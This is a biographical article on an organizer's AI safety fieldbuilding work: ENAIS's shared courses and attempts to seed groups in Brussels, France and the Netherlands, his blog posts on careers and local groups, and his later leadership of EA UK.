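The European Network for AI Safety (ENAIS) began in March 2023, when a group of European researchers and organizers decided that people in the field knew too little about each other's work. They wanted a central place to find collaborators, events and openings. ENAIS said it kept to Europe because a European body could deal better with local matters such as the EU AI Act, and because free travel within the Schengen area makes joint events easier. At first it had a sign-up database, a map of cities with AI safety groups or researchers, and a board of temporary volunteers. The founders thanked nine people for their help, without saying what each had done. One of them was Gáspár, who already had an AI safety group in Budapest.

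They left the longer-term strategy to future directors and told anyone interested in those jobs not to quit their current one yet, since there was no funding. Gáspár later became one of these directors. In February 2026 EA UK wrote that he had been a part-time director of ENAIS "for the past two years". This suggests he started around early 2024, although he had already left by October 2025. In August 2024 he was co-director with Manuel Allgaier, who had previously run EA Germany. By March 2025 he was signing as director, and Allgaier's name no longer appeared. The job was part-time throughout, alongside his work for AI Safety Hungary and Amplify.

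### Shared courses

Some of the work was simple coordination. ENAIS held a 25-minute call for European organizers, usually on the last Tuesday of each month, and Gáspár invited them to subscribe to a newsletter and add themselves to a directory.

ENAIS's main program was AIS Collab, which let local groups run an introductory course together. Each group advertised a common application form, found discussion leaders if it could, and kept in touch with the keenest participants afterward. A central team handled applications and scheduling and trained the discussion leaders. *AI Safety Collab 2026 Winter* (ENAIS, Lili and Dennis, 2025) estimated that an organizer would need two to ten hours a week while advertising the course and at most three once it had started. AI Safety Hungary had been sharing its course with AI Safety Dublin since summer 2024, so Gáspár already knew the arrangement on a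 small scale.

Dennis Howell, ENAIS's head of operations, led the program. By October 2025 ENAIS counted its participants in the thousands but gave no breakdown. Before the spring 2025 round, AI Safety Collab reported that 63% of earlier participants had completed the course, with an average rating of 8.9 out of 10. By December the completion rate for recent rounds was 54% and the rating 9.5. The higher rating may not mean the course had improved, since people who drop out are less likely to fill in a feedback form. The winter round was also much shorter, with an orientation week and four weeks of discussions instead of the eight weeks in spring.

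Local groups could also ask Amplify to run their ads. For the summer 2025 round, Amplify's help was free, but groups had to provide some money for the ads, according to ENAIS's *AI Safety Collab 2025 Summer*. This suited ENAIS and Amplify, both of which Gáspár was helping to run. It may also partly explain why so many of Amplify's clients were small volunteer groups, and funders later held this against Amplify.

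ENAIS shared staff with the Hungarian groups too. Kambar Orazbekov was policy lead at both ENAIS and AI Safety Hungary, and in summer 2025 he helped launch Deep Dive, a more advanced policy course. Lili Csabai worked on AIS Collab while running operations for both Hungarian groups.

ENAIS had little money to spend on its main program. When a reader asked whether it would pay discussion leaders in the winter 2026 round, ENAIS replied that it could not afford to. This did not necessarily threaten the course, since volunteers had also led most of AI Safety Hungary's discussions.

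### The attempt to start a group in Brussels

Gáspár also tried to start groups in places that had none, and Brussels is the best-documented example. He argued for a group there in *Help us seed AI Safety Brussels* in August 2024, writing that the city had several think tanks doing good work on AI safety, but no established group with paid staff to connect people or reach newcomers. As far as he knew, it had no university groups either.

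He was most interested in courses for professionals. Both the field and the EU AI Office, which helps enforce the AI Act, were short of senior people. The specialists already in Brussels could have taught newcomers, but they were busy with their own policy work. A paid organizer could draw on their contacts to make a course attractive to other policy professionals, then help participants find jobs. Gáspár listed six organizations that already did outreach to professionals, and thought the work would be neglected even if they all doubled in size.

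He believed that one organizer or a small team could introduce hundreds of professionals a year to AI safety. That was ambitious, given that he wrote in the same post that he had provided introductory courses to just over 300 people, across both Hungarian groups and several years. Most of them were students, who are easier to recruit.

Gáspár warned that a new group would be much riskier in Brussels than in most cities, because so much AI policy is made there. He did not specify the risks, but he said the group would not seek meetings with policy staff at places like the European Parliament, since the think tanks were better placed to do that. Presumably he feared that an inexperienced group could damage relationships that others had spent years building. He asked for criticism of the plan, especially from anyone who thought the group would do more harm than good.

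Two local people, an independent AI policy researcher and a software engineer who organized EA Brussels, were helping him, but the project still needed a founder. In December 2024 ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS Brussels* invited people to express interest in the job. It offered 20–40 hours a week and a salary of €80,000–120,000 before tax, and the first programs were to begin in early 2025. However, ENAIS had not yet secured the funding, so it would either hold an open hiring round later or help the best candidates apply for grants themselves. That was a lot to ask of the experienced people it wanted, most of whom would have had to give up a secure job.

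The group does not seem to have started. ENAIS did not mention it in October 2025 when it gave examples of groups it had helped to start. BlueDot Impact, the training organization whose courses Gáspár had used in Budapest, has held events in Brussels. About 25 people signed up for the first, *AI Safety Meet-Up Brussels*, and a later one, *Brussels AI Safety Meetup*, combined short talks with drinks. These events meet some of the need for networking, but they do not replace a local organizer who follows up with people for months.

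### Groups in other countries

On the same day in December, ENAIS also advertised for someone to found a group in France. ENAIS's *Executive Director for AIS France* described a similar partnership with organizers in Paris, and nothing seems to have come of that either. France had less need for a new group because it already had CeSIA, a national AI safety organization that grew out of a student network. Jonathan Claybrough, an ENAIS board member, did contract research for CeSIA.

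ENAIS did better in the Netherlands, where it had more to build on. Student groups in at least five cities and several advocacy organizations had already been meeting to coordinate their work, and the *Dutch AI Safety Coordination Forum* lists ENAIS as a participant. When ENAIS advertised for a Dutch founder in March 2025, six people signed the advertisement alongside Gáspár, including James Herbert of EA Netherlands and the founders of student groups in Eindhoven, Tilburg and Rotterdam. The Dutch Network for AI Safety later launched in Amsterdam at an event it hosted with BlueDot Impact and EA Netherlands. BlueDot's *AI Safety Meet-up Amsterdam* shows that 37 people signed up. Howell, who ran ENAIS's operations, was a co-founder of the network.

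ENAIS also counts AI Safety Dublin among the groups it helped to start. The group's team page lists Gáspár alongside people who had studied or done research in Ireland. ENAIS therefore had local people to work with in both countries, and it is hard to tell how much they would have done without its help.

Around mid-2025, an organizer planning similar work from Zürich wrote in *A Distributed Approach to European AI Safety Coordination* that they were glad ENAIS existed and thought it did good work, but had "something much bigger" in mind for an international network. The organizer thought the two most likely reasons ENAIS had not become that were too little funding and national organizations that were not yet strong enough. Gáspár had been trying to fix the second problem.

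### Leaving ENAIS

On October 3, 2025, gergo and ENAIS (2025) advertised for his replacement in *ENAIS is looking for an Executive Director (apply by 20th October)*. The advertisement described him as ENAIS's previous executive director and the incoming director of EA UK, so he had accepted that job at least four months before EA UK announced it. He had joined ENAIS's board and would help choose the new director and settle them in.

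The new director would work 20–25 hours a week for €25–40 an hour, on a six-month contract that ENAIS could renew if it had the money. The board wanted someone to shape the strategy, start new programs and raise funds for them. It left open whether ENAIS should keep seeding groups.

ENAIS had hoped the new director would start in November or early December, but it does not seem to have announced one. In spring 2026, the newest forum post it listed was still the call for groups to join the winter course. It is also unclear whether Gáspár is still on the board. His current profile describes his time at ENAIS as past, but he may mean only the director's job.

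### Writing for organizers and job seekers

While at ENAIS, Gáspár started The Field Building Blog to share what organizers tell one another at conferences but rarely write down. He kept explaining the same points about funding and retreats to new organizers, and wrote in *Building Capacity* that the blog would at least give him somewhere to send them. He thought some of the material was too edgy for the EA Forum. A reader of his introduction to the blog saw stronger reasons for staying on the forum than for leaving it. Gáspár has also posted regularly on the forum.

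He renamed the blog in January 2026. In *The Field Building Blog is now called Building Capacity*, gergo (2026) explained that he also wanted to write about marketing, communications and culture, and that little else would change.

His most discussed post on careers, *Why experienced professionals fail to land high-impact roles (FBB #5)* (gergo, 2025), was about the kind of people he had hoped to reach in Brussels. Published in April 2025, it described a pattern he had heard about from dozens of people at conferences. Experienced professionals take an introductory course, decide to change careers and apply for very competitive jobs. Employers reject them early without explaining why, sometimes even for jobs below their level.

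He thought many of them had the skills but lacked what he called "context". By this he meant knowing what the organizations do and why, having met people who work there, and knowing the field's ideas, books, history and culture. One skilled professional had applied to be chief of staff at Open Philanthropy and could not understand being rejected in the first round. Soon afterward, this person went to an EAG conference and told Gáspár that they now understood.

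He argued that context matters most in management, fieldbuilding and broad strategy work, and less in operations, marketing or specialized technical research. He also guessed that 30–50% of paid jobs in the movement never go through an open hiring round, because employers hire people they already know or turn volunteers into staff. He therefore advised newcomers to go to conferences, volunteer on small projects and team up with younger people who know the community well. In the comments, Conor Barnes agreed about closed hiring but thought it depended heavily on seniority, and estimated the share at over 80% for senior hires and about 20% for junior ones.

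David Kristoffersson, who hires for a small AI safety and governance group, disagreed about how much insider knowledge employers need from candidates. He wanted candidates to take AI risk seriously and understand the central ideas, but did not mind if they didn't know terms like "takeoff speed". He thought the community already hired too many insiders. Gáspár welcomed the distinction between knowing an idea and knowing the word for it. This distinction weakens the case for his reading list more than it weakens his main argument, since newcomers may still need time to learn the ideas.

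The psychologist Geoffrey Miller argued that Gáspár had overlooked prejudice against older people, and against anyone who did not share the left-leaning politics common in the movement. Gáspár did not reply to him, but Patrick Gruban, who had just turned 50 and worked at Successif, a career-advice organization for professionals, said Miller's criticism did not match his experience. Gruban accepted, though, that organizations unaware of their biases can end up hiring people much like their founders.

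Gáspár's own post gives some support to Miller's point about age. He expected employers filling senior roles to prefer a less experienced person with plenty of context over an older one they might have to argue with about which risks matter most. He added that older people's minds are probably harder to change on average. An employer who reasons this way may turn down an older applicant who has done all the reading. Since most rejected applicants get no feedback, neither they nor Gáspár can easily tell which explanation applies.

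Others questioned how quickly people could catch up. Tom Rowlands of Open Philanthropy, speaking for himself, said that a financier who wanted to become a grantmaker might need far more than a list of concepts and organizations. More recently, a commenter told Gáspár that some readers took "context" to mean technical knowledge and signed up for technical courses they did not need. Gáspár replied that he had not thought of this and that it did sound like a problem.

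Gáspár published *The Three Pillars*, his guide for local groups, in January 2026, the month he took over at EA UK. The three pillars are courses, advice and introductions, which make up a group's usual work. Much of the guide covers activities he thinks groups should leave out. He advises against introductory talks because people can enjoy one without doing anything differently afterwards. He is equally doubtful about offering career calls to people who know nothing about the subject, since few of them go on to take a course. He also sees little point in trying to win over professors who have no interest in AI safety, because their funding and years of earlier work give them reasons to stay on other topics.

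Gáspár had tried some of this himself. His groups had been unhappy with hackathons they ran with other charities, where participants drifted toward more familiar topics such as AI in healthcare. AI Safety Hungary's university lectures had also done poorly, though EA Hungary's talk at a technology company had gone better.

He tells new organizers to spend at least six months on the basics before trying anything as ambitious as a conference or research fellowship, unless they already have a strong record. He expected some to disagree with him about academics, but nobody posted an objection under the guide.

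### Taking over EA UK

Effective Altruism UK was in good financial shape but had lost most of its staff. In the year to March 2025 it took in £136,491 and spent £77,081, according to the Charity Commission. In its annual report, Effective Altruism UK (2025) put its reserves for community building at about £99,000, or 18 months of spending, though CEA had paid much of that in advance. It had two employees that year. By April 2026 it had only Gáspár and a part-time virtual assistant, and one commenter was pleased to see it "running again".

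The year's grants included £3,000 to SoGive, where Gáspár had once volunteered. SoGive's Sanjay Joshi was back on EA UK's board by April 2026. The 2024–25 annual report does not list him as a trustee, and it is not clear whether he helped hire Gáspár.

The board announced the appointment on February 12, 2026. Gáspár had recently moved to London and said his priority for the coming months was to apply his strategy for local groups to the UK. He also wanted to hear from as many people as possible about what EA UK should do and expected to hire one or two people soon. By April he was planning one more hire by the end of the year.

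That month he described the work so far in a post called "What does EA UK do?". EA UK mainly served as a first point of contact for people who wanted to get involved. Some came through its website and a few through organizations such as 80,000 Hours. Gáspár gave them career advice, and those who needed more help also got regular coaching and comments on funding applications. Other organizations offered one-off advice, but he thought people gained from hearing several views and were unlikely to find the longer coaching elsewhere.

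He had also heard that London's community was hard to enter without already knowing someone and consisted of several circles that rarely mixed. EA UK held a meetup for newcomers with the coworking space Impact First and opened its online events page to other organizers, who ran most of the events listed there.

EA UK was not running any courses, even though courses come first in *The Three Pillars*. Gáspár hoped to offer some later, either for complete beginners or for people who had finished an introductory course and did not know what to do next. He called the stage after an introductory course a "valley of death", much the same gap he had described in his post on experienced professionals. To run both kinds of course, he would first have to raise money for contractors.

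He acknowledged that EA UK was doing many things at once, but said most of them took only a few hours a week. He thought a national group should hold a community together rather than concentrate on a single program, though he was willing to drop activities that turned out not to be worth the time. It is hard to judge from outside how well this has worked, because he gave no figures for calls, coaching or attendance.

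The largest project was EAGxUK, a conference for students and early-career professionals. Gáspár asked forum readers in February where to hold it, and in March EAGxUK advertised six part-time organizing jobs at £25–29 an hour. By late April EA UK had hired a team lead with support from CEA. Effective Altruism UK's *Various Lead Roles* gave the conference dates as September 18–20. The organizers do not seem to have published attendance figures or an account of how the event went.
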